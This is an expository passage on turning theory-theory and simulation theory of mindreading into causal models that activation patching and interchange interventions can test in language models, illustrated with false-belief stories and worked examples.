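# Turning theories of mindreading into causal models that activation patching can test

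## What mindreading theories claim and how activation patching can test them

Mindreading is attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and using them to predict or explain what that person does. Psychologists and philosophers also call it theory of mind, mentalizing or folk psychology. For example, Anna puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Ben moves it to a box while she is away. To work out that Anna thinks the marble is still in the basket, one has to keep her outdated belief separate from the marble's actual location.

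This kind of story, in which a character misses a change and the question depends on the character's outdated belief, is called a false-belief task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, children begin to pass it at around four, while many three-year-olds name the object's real location. Researchers now give the same task to language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would. The strongest models now match people on many such tests, though according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small changes in format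 can still cause errors.

Theories of mindreading describe the process that produces an answer about someone's mental state. With people, researchers have to infer that process largely from the outside. With a language model, they can use activation patching, which means stopping the computation partway, changing one piece of it, and seeing whether the answer changes as a given theory predicts.

### A right answer can come about in several ways

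A model that completes "Anna thinks the marble is in the" with "basket" may have inferred what Anna saw. It may instead have picked the container the story mentions first, or the one that no longer holds the marble. Or it may have learned that, in stories like this, sentences with "thinks" tend to name the wrong location.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tried to separate such influences. From 12 scenarios they built 192 passages, varying whether the character saw the move, which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the closing sentence was about what the character thinks or only about where he looks. They ran the passages through 41 openly available models and compared the probabilities of the two locations. The character's knowledge made a reliable difference in 14 of the models. The best model reached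 74.5% accuracy, against 82.7% for people. Both people and models leaned further towards the false-belief answer after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the size of this effect in people fell within the range found among the models. These were fairly small models, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how well the best models of 2026 would do. The effect of the verb is more troubling, because a wording cue can favour "basket" without any computation about what Anna saw.

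In an older example, Tomer Ullman altered a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the usual version, but it often still said the character believed the bag contained chocolate.

Better test design removes some of these shortcuts, but designers can exclude only the ones they think of. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) states the principle that no process easier than mindreading should be able to account for success. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies a similar standard to questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Ben thinks that Anna thinks the marble is. It classes a question as shortcut-solvable if, for example, the right answer matches the marble's actual location or Ben's or Anna's own belief about where it is.

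Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two questions that participants in the debate tend to conflate: whether a language model attributes the same mental states as people do given the same observations, and whether it uses the same computation to do so. A lookup table can multiply correctly without using the algorithm people use. In their other example, a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot passes the mirror test, a standard test of self-recognition, without recognising itself.

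Behaviour can still help distinguish algorithms that lead to different choices. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play two repeated strategy games, then fitted rival accounts of their reasoning to the choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in one game and outperformed them in the other. However, fitting accounts to choices cannot separate two algorithms that give the same answer to every story, and Sohail and colleagues warn that identical choices need not come from the same process.

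### Theory-theory, simulation theory and their rivals

According to theory-theory, a mindreader applies a body of knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge is mostly tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar, and consists of rough laws connecting what people perceive, believe, want and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives two examples. Other things equal, someone with working eyes who faces an object in good conditions will see it, and someone who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will decide to act. Using such laws, a mindreader can infer that Anna saw the marble go into the basket, saw nothing later to change her mind, and so still believes it is there. Some theory-theorists think that children build up this knowledge as scientists build theories, while others think that it matures in an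 innate part of the mind dedicated to mindreading. Alan Leslie, who takes the innate view, adds that the mindreader by default ascribes a belief that matches reality, here "box", and that a separate selection process has to suppress it and pick another candidate.

Simulation theorists think that mindreading needs little or no such knowledge, because predictors can use their own minds. Predictors imagine themselves in the other person's situation, feed the pretend beliefs and desires into their own reasoning, and attribute the result to that person. This reasoning runs "off-line", meaning that its result does not lead them to act. In Anna's case, predictors imagine having put the marble in the basket and having seen nothing since, ask themselves where the marble is, and ascribe the answer to her. They have to keep their own knowledge that the marble is in the box out of the pretence, which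 takes effort. Simulation theorists therefore expect egocentric errors, in which people ascribe their own view to someone who does not share it.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. One can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or build a model and run it. In Anna's case, both methods give the same answer, the basket. Other accounts propose that people read mental states from visible features or follow simpler rules. There are also Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and interactionism, whose defenders doubt that mindreading plays a primary role in social understanding.

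### What there is to patch in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their results to the token's existing vector, and the running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to a memory in which attention heads write to and read from small regions of their own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token, such as "basket"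 or "box".

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. If the network keeps track of Anna's belief, those activations must encode it. Patching can test, for example, whether the residual stream at the word "leaves" comes to carry the fact that Anna is gone, and whether a head in a later layer retrieves that fact when the network reaches the question.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a chosen activation from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers process the result. In Millière and Buckner's example, the inputs are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". If the network reads the sentence about Germany but answers "Paris" after receiving one activation from the run on France, that activation carries something the network uses to name the capital. Below, the original story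 is the one whose run the researcher alters, and the counterfactual story is the one that supplies the replacement. (Millière and Buckner instead call the input that supplies the activation "original", and other authors use the terms "base" and "source".) The replacement can be as large as the whole residual vector at one layer and token, as in *Beyond Belief Nesting*'s experiments on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, or as small as a few directions within that vector.

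Patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. For Anna, one would change only "leaves the room" to "stays and watches". The usual measure is a patch score, which records how far the swap moves the output towards that of the run that supplied the activation. A high score means that the patched place matters for the answer. It does not show what the place represents or what rule connects it to the answer, and a theory of mindreading makes claims about both.

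### Causal models and interventions

A causal model states such claims in a testable form. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set V of variables, where each variable X has a set Val(X) of possible values and a mechanism F_X that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. Variables without parents take their values from the input. To run a model without loops, one fills in the input and then computes each remaining variable after its parents.

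A small model of Anna's story needs five variables:

- S, the place where Anna puts the marble
- E, the place where the marble ends up
- P, which is 1 if Anna sees the move and 0 if she does not
- B, the place where Anna takes the marble to be
- A, the answer to the question about Anna's belief

The first three are inputs. The other two have these mechanisms:

F_B(S, E, P) = E if P = 1, and S if P = 0

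F_A(B) = B

With S = basket, E = box and P = 0, the model gives B = basket and A = basket. B is a belief variable, which means its value is the content that a character is taken to believe. The model is much less detailed than either theory, since theory-theorists and simulation theorists would each have to explain how B comes about.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. M[B ← box] is the model M with B held at "box". In this model the answer is "box", whatever Anna saw, because B no longer depends on S, E or P. The mechanisms downstream of B stay the same.

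An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets a variable to the value it takes in a second run. Let o be the original story, c the counterfactual one, and X(c) the value of X when the model runs on c. The interchange intervention on X runs M[X ← X(c)] on o. Suppose o is Anna's story, and in c she stays and watches the move. Then B(c) = box, and with B set to this value, the model answers "box" to the story in which Anna was away.

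Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged are just as useful. Suppose we swap in E from a counterfactual story in which Anna leaves and Ben moves the marble to a drawer. The marble is now in the drawer, but P is still 0, so B and the answer both stay at "basket". If a network contains a counterpart of E, swapping it should change the marble's represented location but not Anna's represented belief.

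Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that an interchange intervention on a neural network is the same operation as activation patching. The new value comes from a run on a real input, so it is always one the variable can take, which isn't guaranteed for a number a researcher makes up.

### When a small model describes a network

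A network is itself a causal model, with activations as its variables and the arithmetic of its layers as its mechanisms. Here L, the low-level model, is the network, and H, the high-level model, is a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. An alignment map assigns each variable of H to a place in L and translates the activations there into values of the variable. This place is often a set of directions spread over many neurons, and finding it is a separate task. The activation that arises there when the network reads a story is translated into the value the variable takes when H runs on the same story. If two stories produce the same activation but H gives the variable a different value for each, the alignment fails.

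The alignment yields two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of H. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)])

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the small model, H, with it. Agreement on ordinary inputs is only a small part of this condition. The network must also respond as H does when someone changes an internal value.

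Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through a case in which the condition holds exactly. The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer True if both pairs match or if neither does. H has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and an output that compares them. The network is small, with weights set by hand to carry out this algorithm. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 81² combinations of original and counterfactual input for swapping one variable and 81³ for swapping both from separate inputs. The network and H agree on all of them.

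Nobody can run through every story in English, and no trained language model is likely to agree with a five-variable model every time. So researchers sample interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It is the share of tested interventions on which the network gives the output that H predicts:

IIA = (interventions on which the outputs agree) / (interventions tested)

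Suppose we think we have found B at some layer and token of a network. We make ten pairs of stories, each with a basket, a box and a drawer, and patch the activation at that place from the counterfactual run into the original run. Since F_A passes B on unchanged, H always predicts the counterfactual belief. The results below are invented.

| Pair | Anna's belief in the original story | Anna's belief in the counterfactual story | H predicts | Network answers | Agreement |
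|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basket | box | box | box | yes |
| 2 | basket | drawer | drawer | drawer | yes |
| 3 | box | basket | basket | basket | yes |
| 4 | box | drawer | drawer | box | no |
| 5 | drawer | basket | basket | basket | yes |
| 6 | drawer | box | box | box | yes |
| 7 | basket | basket | basket | basket | yes |
| 8 | box | box | box | box | yes |
| 9 | drawer | drawer | drawer | basket | no |
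| 10 | basket | basket | basket | basket | yes |

The outputs agree in eight cases out of ten, so IIA = 0.8. One failure was pair 4, where the answer did not change, so the patch carried too little information. The other was pair 9, where the answer changed although Anna believes the same thing in both stories, so the patch must have carried other information too, perhaps the marble's actual location.

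The score of 0.8 comes partly from pairs 7 to 10, where the prediction is that nothing changes. Patching an irrelevant part of the network would also satisfy that prediction, and would score 0.4 overall if the network answers all the unpatched stories correctly. On the six pairs where the belief differs, the place we patched scores 5/6 and the irrelevant one scores zero. IIA thus depends on which interventions are sampled, so the formal definition averages over a stated probability distribution of interventions. If the original and counterfactual inputs are always identical, IIA is the same as ordinary test accuracy.

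In this example, even a score of 1.0 would not show that a place in the network holds a belief. B and A always have the same value, so a place late in the network that holds the finished answer would also pass every row of the table. Distinguishing the two requires questions for which the belief and the answer differ, such as where the marble really is.

### Why finding a belief does not show that the network uses it

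Many studies of belief in language models rely on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether Anna's belief is true. If a probe does well on new stories, the activations contain that information, but later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it. On the philosophical account they adopt, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong. A standard probe tests only the first condition.

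Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and broke its activations down into thousands of separate features. They ranked these features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did. The study covers one model and one probe, and the probe reads whether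 a statement is true, not what someone believes. Still, the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected the model's answers, even though its overall direction was known to affect behaviour.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports something similar in transformers that predict sequences produced by several interacting parts. "Belief" here means the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden state of each part. Probes could read these probabilities from the activations, but the researchers had to fit a separate map from beliefs to activations for patching, because the probes sometimes seemed to have found directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output.

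Some work on false-belief stories goes beyond decoding. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which probes on attention heads could separately decode the protagonist's belief and the actual state of the world. When the researchers pushed activations along the probes' directions, performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed, including on tasks the probes had not been trained on, so these directions have some influence on behaviour. An interchange intervention is a stricter test than a change in performance because it requires a specific answer. If the patched-in belief comes from a story in which Anna thinks the marble is in the drawer, the network has to answer "drawer".

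### Testing a theory of human minds on a network

Researchers can test theories about people on a machine because the same algorithm can run on different physical parts. This justification goes back to the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parsing, the assignment of grammatical structure to a string of words, which both a brain and a computer can do. So far as theory-theory and simulation theory describe the steps between hearing Anna's story and answering the question, they are claims about an algorithm, and we can ask whether any system that answers the question takes those steps. Simulation theorists often add a claim about machinery, that people use the same mechanism to reason for themselves and on another's behalf.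 We can likewise ask whether the same parts of the network do both jobs.

Researchers can also run experiments on artificial networks that they cannot run on brains. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a science of the mind with unlimited power to record and alter neural activity, and observe that researchers often already have this power over artificial networks, within the limits of their computing resources. They add that such access would not itself be an explanation. Researchers would still need a hypothesis about the algorithm, which theories of mindreading can provide.

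A match between a theory and a network is a finding about that network, on the kind of stories in the test. People may work differently, because f and f′ may differ even where one of them fits a theory well. A match, even an exact one with simulation theory, also has no bearing on whether the network is conscious. Simulation theorists describe the more deliberate kind of simulation in people as typically conscious and under voluntary control, but a causal model has only variables and mechanisms, none of which represents experience.

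## How to write theory-theory as a causal model with explicit belief variables

Interchange interventions require a theory stated as variables and mechanisms, so researchers have to restate theory-theory in that form before they can compare it with a network. Some theory-theorists wanted such a restatement for other reasons. In 2012 the psychologists Gopnik and Wellman admitted in *Reconstructing constructivism* that theory-theory had suffered from a "central theoretical vagueness" about how minds represent and revise theories. They proposed causal models as the remedy, and other researchers had already begun to build some.

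### From prose to variables

The translation takes five steps.

1. List what the mindreader represents, according to the theory. For Anna's story, theory-theorists would include where the marble is, what Anna saw and what she believes.
2. Give each item a variable and a range of values. A location can be basket, box or drawer, and whether Anna saw something can be 1 or 0.
3. Draw the parents of each variable, which are the items the mindreader uses directly to work it out.
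4. Write the mechanism. It has to give a value for every combination of the parents' values, including combinations that no ordinary story produces, because interventions can create them.
5. Mark each choice that the theory's defenders never made. Two people can make it differently and both call the result theory-theory, so a failed test may count against one version only.

The choice of variables is part of the hypothesis, because models with different variables can give the same outputs for the same inputs. Geiger and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the task about two pairs of shapes. One model checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. Another computes the answer directly from all four items and has a separate variable for whether the first pair matches. Both models give the same answer to every input, but changing the variable for the first pair changes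 the answer only in the model that compares the pairs.

### The marble story

The inputs are S (the marble's first location), E (its final location) and P (whether Anna saw the move), as before, plus a new one, Q. Q is "belief" when the question is about what Anna thinks and "reality" when it is about where the marble is. Two intermediate variables represent what the mindreader works out. R is the marble's actual location, and B is where Anna thinks it is. The output, A, is the answer.

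F_R(E) = E

F_B(S, E, P) = E if P = 1, and S if P = 0

F_A(R, B, Q) = B if Q = belief, and R if Q = reality

We can run Anna's story by hand with S = basket, E = box, P = 0 and Q = belief. R copies E, so R = box. Anna did not see the move (P = 0), so B copies S and B = basket. Since Q = belief, A copies B and the answer is "basket". Q sets the frame, which is the perspective under which the model reads out a value.

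| Story | Q | R | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is away | belief | box | basket | basket |
| Anna is away | reality | box | basket | box |
| Anna watches the move | belief | box | box | box |
| Anna watches the move | reality | box | box | box |

When Anna is away, the two questions get different answers even though R and B stay the same. So B is no longer just another name for the answer, as it was in the five-variable model.

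The folk laws appear here as mechanisms. F_B combines two of them: people believe what they see, and they keep believing it until something changes their mind. Whether this makes the model a version of theory-theory depends on what counts as a theory. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) count any internally stored body of information about a domain as a theory, even if it consists only of connection strengths in a network. On this broad definition, a network that implements F_B in its weights has a tacit theory. But the definition also makes theory-theory harder to distinguish from simulation theory, because people's own decision-making may also use stored information. Other writers reserve "theory" for stored rules or sentences. They would need another variable, say K, that holds the rule and that F_B takes as an input.

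The model also leaves out the steps needed to compute P. In the computer-generated stories of *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), when a person puts an object in a container, someone outside the room secretly sees it 19.9% of the time, and someone inside fails to notice 11.1% of the time. A network that reads such stories therefore cannot compute P from who is in the room alone. A fuller model would give P its own parent variables for presence, attention and line of sight.

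### Why it matters what else the belief affects

People use the beliefs they attribute to others to explain and predict behavior and to choose their own actions, as well as to answer questions about beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Someone who attributes this belief and desire to him can explain why he has left the house, predict where he is going, and meet him there.

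To add this to the marble model, let D be 1 if Anna wants the marble and 0 if she does not. Let G be the place she goes, and let U be 1 if she is surprised when she learns where the marble is.

F_G(B, D) = B if D = 1, and nowhere if D = 0

F_U(B, R) = 1 if B ≠ R, and 0 if B = R

F_G is the law that people act to get what they want given what they believe. If Anna was away and wants her marble, she goes to the basket, and the news that it is in the box surprises her. If someone sets B to "box" and changes nothing else, the answer to the belief question becomes "box", Anna goes to the box, and the news no longer surprises her. A theory-theorist who accepts this model has to expect all three changes from this one intervention.

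A model without belief variables can match the belief model on every unaltered story. It needs one rule for answering the question, another for where Anna goes ("people return to where they last saw what they want") and a third for when she is surprised. Each rule takes S, E and P as direct inputs, which makes nine arrows, while the belief model has three into B and three out of it. But the model without beliefs has no single intermediate variable that changes all three outputs. The two models would differ much less if B affected only the answer to one question.

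Chimpanzee researchers have had the same dispute but have not been able to settle it by intervening on B. According to *Snipping or Editing?*, advocates of chimpanzee mindreading argue that one hypothesis about mental states unifies many behaviours that would otherwise each need their own rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that a mindreading chimpanzee would need rules about behaviour as well, so one may as well drop the mental states. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck points out that statistical criteria, which trade a model's fit against its complexity, can show the advantages of an intervening variable but give no way to test for one. Patching does give a way, if the tests cover several outputs, but so far they may not. For example, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested who believes what, with colour words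 as answers, and say that their items do not test the prediction of action.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

*Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Goodman, Baker and colleagues, 2006) presents a model of the false-belief task that has much the same structure. It is a Bayesian network, a causal model whose mechanisms give probabilities instead of a single value. Its five variables are the toy's location, whether Sally could see someone move it, her belief, her desire, and where she looks. With probability ε she wants something other than the toy and looks in either place at random. With probability γ she changes her mind about the location without having seen the move, perhaps because her sister told her.

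They compare a "perspective theorist", who uses this model, with a "copy theorist", who assumes that beliefs always match the world. Their example settings have average values of 1/11 for ε and 1/6 for γ. If Sally was away when the toy went from the basket to the box, the chance that she looks in the basket is then

perspective theorist: (1 − ε)(1 − γ) + ε/2 ≈ 0.80

copy theorist: ε/2 ≈ 0.05

We can also use the model to infer Sally's mental states from her actions. Suppose she goes straight to the box. The perspective theorist can explain this by saying that she found out about the move and wants her toy, with probability (1 − ε)γ ≈ 0.15, or that she wants something else, with probability ε/2 ≈ 0.05. The first explanation is therefore more probable, at about 77%. The copy theorist can explain her choice only by what she wants. When Goodman and colleagues showed children this "psychic" outcome,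 one child who had expected the character to look in the old place said, "I think he heard his sister going over there."

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, applied the idea to people moving through space. In one of their animations, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he had most wanted Mexican food and had thought, wrongly, that the Mexican truck was behind the building. The model gave similar judgements. For a single action, it computes

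Pr(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ Pr(action | new belief, desires) × Pr(new belief | percept, prior belief) × Pr(percept | situation) × Pr(prior belief, desires, situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first three factors on the right are small theories of planning, belief change and perception, and the last is what the observer assumed beforehand. Researchers call this approach Bayesian inverse planning, because it uses a model of how people plan to work back from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it. Unlike the marble model, it has a percept separate from the resulting belief, a prior belief, and desires that the student weighs against the effort of walking. Baker and colleagues also built a version in which the student always knows the true state of the world, but it could not reproduce the joint judgements about beliefs and desires. Jern and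 Kemp (2011) propose using influence diagrams, which extend Bayesian networks with a notion of goal-directed action, for the same purpose.

Used as hypotheses about a network, these models claim more than their designers did. Goodman and colleagues say that theirs describes what people can do, not the process by which they do it. The direction of the arrows also needs care. They run from belief to action because Sally's belief causes her action. A mindreader who hears where Sally went, and works out what she believes, goes the other way. In a causal model of that mindreader, the action is an input:

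F_B(G, D) = G if D = 1, and unknown if D = 0

If a mindreader infers beliefs from actions, changing its record of where Sally went should change the belief it attributes to her. A causal model that copied the Bayesian network unchanged would predict no change in that belief.

### Stored beliefs and beliefs computed on demand

Theory-theorists describe what people conclude about Anna, but rarely when they conclude it. A mindreader could update Anna's belief after each event, or keep a record of the events and work out her belief only when asked. The difference shows in a longer story, where X_t is the marble's location after event t and B_t is Anna's belief at that point.

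| Event | X_t | Does Anna see it? | B_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna puts the marble in the basket | basket | yes | basket |
| 2. Ben moves it to the box | box | no | basket |
| 3. Ben moves it to the drawer | drawer | yes | drawer |
| 4. Ben moves it back to the basket | basket | no | drawer |

A mindreader who stores beliefs uses the rule

B_t = X_t if Anna sees event t, and B_{t−1} if she does not

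and reads off B_4 = drawer at the end. A mindreader who computes beliefs on demand has no variable for Anna's belief until the question arrives. They then look for the latest event that Anna saw, which is event 3, and read off where the marble was after it. The two give the same answer to every story. Storing takes constant upkeep, for every character and every object, while computing on demand takes a search.

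Researchers have written programs of both kinds. The generator in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* updates its state with every action and draws its questions from the final beliefs. The solver in *Beyond Belief Nesting* searches backwards through a list of records when it gets a question. Steele and colleagues conclude that trained networks re-read the value from the context when a question arrives, rather than holding it in a dedicated store.

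An experiment in *Beyond Belief Nesting* is compatible with both versions, though it may seem to support the same conclusion. When Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered correctly, blocking attention to the paragraph with the decisive event lowered the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. The models therefore depend on that paragraph. But a model that stores beliefs could have computed the belief while reading the paragraph and stored it at those tokens, in which case blocking attention to the paragraph would also block access to the belief.

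Either version can treat a sentence such as "Anna believes the marble is in the drawer" as one more event, so that the latest information determines what she believes. GPT-4o-mini mostly behaved like this in a small test by Steele and colleagues. They stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then had someone paint the object another colour. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw this happen, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when she did not.

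### Separate characters and nested beliefs

Folk laws are general, so F_B should work for Ben as well as for Anna, but the two could have separate belief variables or share one. The generator in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* has one first-order belief for each person and object, and one second-order belief for each ordered pair of people and each object. Three people and two objects therefore make 6 first-order and 12 second-order beliefs. A network that computes beliefs on demand could store whichever belief the question is about in a single place.

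The mindreader has beliefs too. R is really the mindreader's own belief about the marble, and in the equations above it has no influence on B. Asakura and Inui (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children*, allow such an influence. In their task, a child finds a toy pig in a Band-Aid box and has to say what Peter, who has not looked inside, thinks is in it. Their Bayesian network has a seeing variable and a belief variable for the child and another pair for Peter, with arrows from the child's variables to his. With probability π_V the child recognises that Peter has not seen inside. With probability π_B the child works out Peter's belief from what he saw, and otherwise copies their own belief, which Asakura and Inui treat as a form of simulation. Leaving out small random errors,

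Pr(child gives the false-belief answer) ≈ π_B × π_V

If π_B is 0.8 and π_V is 0.7, about 56% of children should pass. Asakura and Inui estimate the two probabilities from simpler tasks, one on whether people can hold different beliefs and one on whether someone who has not looked knows what is inside. They report that the model fits data on preschool children well.

A causal model cannot compute one person's belief about another's belief from the two people's own beliefs alone. Suppose Anna secretly watches through the window as Ben moves the marble from the basket to the box. Both now think it is in the box, but Ben thinks that Anna thinks it is in the basket. If she had stood next to him, both would still think it was in the box, but Ben would think that Anna thought so too. The nested belief therefore needs another parent variable, for whether Ben thinks Anna saw the move.

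*Beyond Belief Nesting* gives a general notation in which each event has a record with the new location and an ordered list of observers. In that list, "Anna → Ben" means that Anna knows what Ben saw but Ben does not know that she saw it. To find what Ben thinks Anna thinks, the solver looks for the latest record that covers "Ben, Anna" in that order. The secret move covers only "Anna, Ben", so the solver uses the earlier record of Anna putting the marble in the basket in front of Ben. When the researchers made the solver step back through each person's own beliefs instead, average accuracy fell by 39.9 percentage points.

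That comparison concerns a program that works from records written by language models, but the researchers also looked at how Gemma and Qwen3 answer unaided. On questions with four nested beliefs, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's matched the right answer to a shorter question, as if the model had dropped one or more people from the end of the chain. In the patching experiments, information about each character reached the final token from that character's name without passing through the other characters. This counts against a causal model that works out one person's belief and uses it to find the next.

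### Which disagreements among theory-theorists survive

Gopnik, among others, compares children to scientists. In a passage quoted in *Theory Theory To The Max*, she says both have the same "powerful and flexible set of cognitive devices". Stich and Nichols doubt that children learn folk psychology the way they learn history or chemistry. They compare it to grammar, which is also complex and quickly learned, and suspect that natural selection has given children innate knowledge or special learning mechanisms.

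Gopnik and Wellman list three marks of a theory: its causal structure, the predictions and what-if inferences it supports, and the way it changes with evidence. An innate theory could share the first two, with the same variables, arrows and mechanisms. A trained network's weights are fixed during a single run, and nothing in the causal model records whether the theory was learned. Theories that disagree about which variables there are would still give different causal models. Cuzzolin's (2026) *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* treats the innate reading as the choice of a class of models, such as belief-desire-intention models, which have an intention variable that the marble model lacks.

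The causal model can represent a theory changing with evidence if it covers more than one story and includes past experience among the parents of K, the variable for the rule itself. Goodman and colleagues simulated such a change. Each round of experience had 20 cases in which the person saw the move, 6 in which they had not seen it but looked in the right place anyway, and one real false belief. The simulation favored the copy theory at first because it is simpler, with no γ to estimate, then favored the perspective theory as the false beliefs accumulated. In their experiment, 45 children each heard two stories and predicted where the character would look. In both stories, 15 children chose the new place and 20 chose the old one. The other 10 switched from the new place to the old one after seeing a character look in the old place, and no child switched the other way.

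For a language model, the comparable experience is training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured false-belief accuracy in Olmo2 models of several sizes at successive training checkpoints, and found that larger models did better. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model began with the copy theorist's rule, B = E, and later came to use P. Researchers would have to patch the model at each checkpoint to see when swapping P begins to change B.

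## How to write simulation theory as a causal model that reuses its own reasoning

Simulation theorists think a mindreader doesn't need F_B, the theory-theory model's rule about what people come to believe. The mindreader already has a way of working out where the marble is, and can run it on what Anna knows instead of on everything they know themselves. A causal model of this view has to represent a single mechanism that works out both where the marble is and where Anna thinks it is.

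### Off-line simulation step by step

In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues describe Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just heard that Maria is Italian. Someone who uses simulation to predict whether Sven will think Maria likes pasta takes three steps.

1. They feed their own inference system two pretend beliefs, that all Italians like pasta and that Maria is Italian.
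2. The system draws the conclusion it would draw from real beliefs, that Maria likes pasta.
3. They do not add this conclusion to their own beliefs. They embed it in a belief about Sven, that he thinks Maria likes pasta.

Decisions work the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank stands outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one there. He uses his decision system on-line when it turns this belief and desire into a decision and he goes in. Someone predicting what Frank will do can use their own decision system off-line by imagining that they have the same belief and desire. Their system will reach the same decision, but they won't act on it.

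According to Nichols and colleagues, a mind could in principle take any of its components off-line. For example, we can predict whether other English speakers will accept a sentence by checking whether it sounds right to us. They contrast this with computer simulation, such as a program that uses stored equations about wind, moisture and trees to predict how a forest fire will spread. A mindreader who worked like that would be using a theory.

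### The marble story with one function

Let O_self be the list, in order, of places where the predictor knows the marble has been. Let O_Anna be the part of that list that Anna knows about. The function f returns the last place on a list.

O_self = (S, E)

O_Anna = (S, E) if P = 1, and (S) if P = 0

R = f(O_self)

B = f(O_Anna)

A = B if Q = belief, and R if Q = reality

In Anna's story, S = basket, E = box and P = 0. The predictor's list is (basket, box), so R = box. Anna's list is (basket), so B = basket, and the answer to the belief question is "basket".

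For every story, R, B and A have the same values here as in the theory-theory model. Setting B to "drawer" also has the same effect in both models. This model differs in using f twice. A theory-theorist would write B = f′(O_Anna), where f′ is a separate rule about what people come to believe, even if it returns the same place as f for every list.

A real mindreader's f would do much more than read the end of a list. If the predictor can tell from a rattle that the marble is in a tin, they can use the same f to tell that Anna, who heard the rattle, thinks it is there. With a separate f′, they would need a second rule about rattles.

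However, f does not produce O_Anna, so something else has to work out which events Anna knows about. The rule that people don't know about changes they missed looks like a piece of theory. Simulation theorists can reply that we imagine being in Anna's position, but the equations above do not explain how imagining this would produce the right list of events.

### From pretend beliefs to a predicted action

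For the decision version, we need a second shared function, d, which turns a desire and a belief about a place into a destination. As before, D is 1 if Anna wants the marble, and G is where she goes. D_self is 1 if the predictor wants it, and C is where the predictor actually goes.

d(place, desire) = place if desire = 1, and nowhere if desire = 0

G = d(B, D)

C = d(R, D_self)

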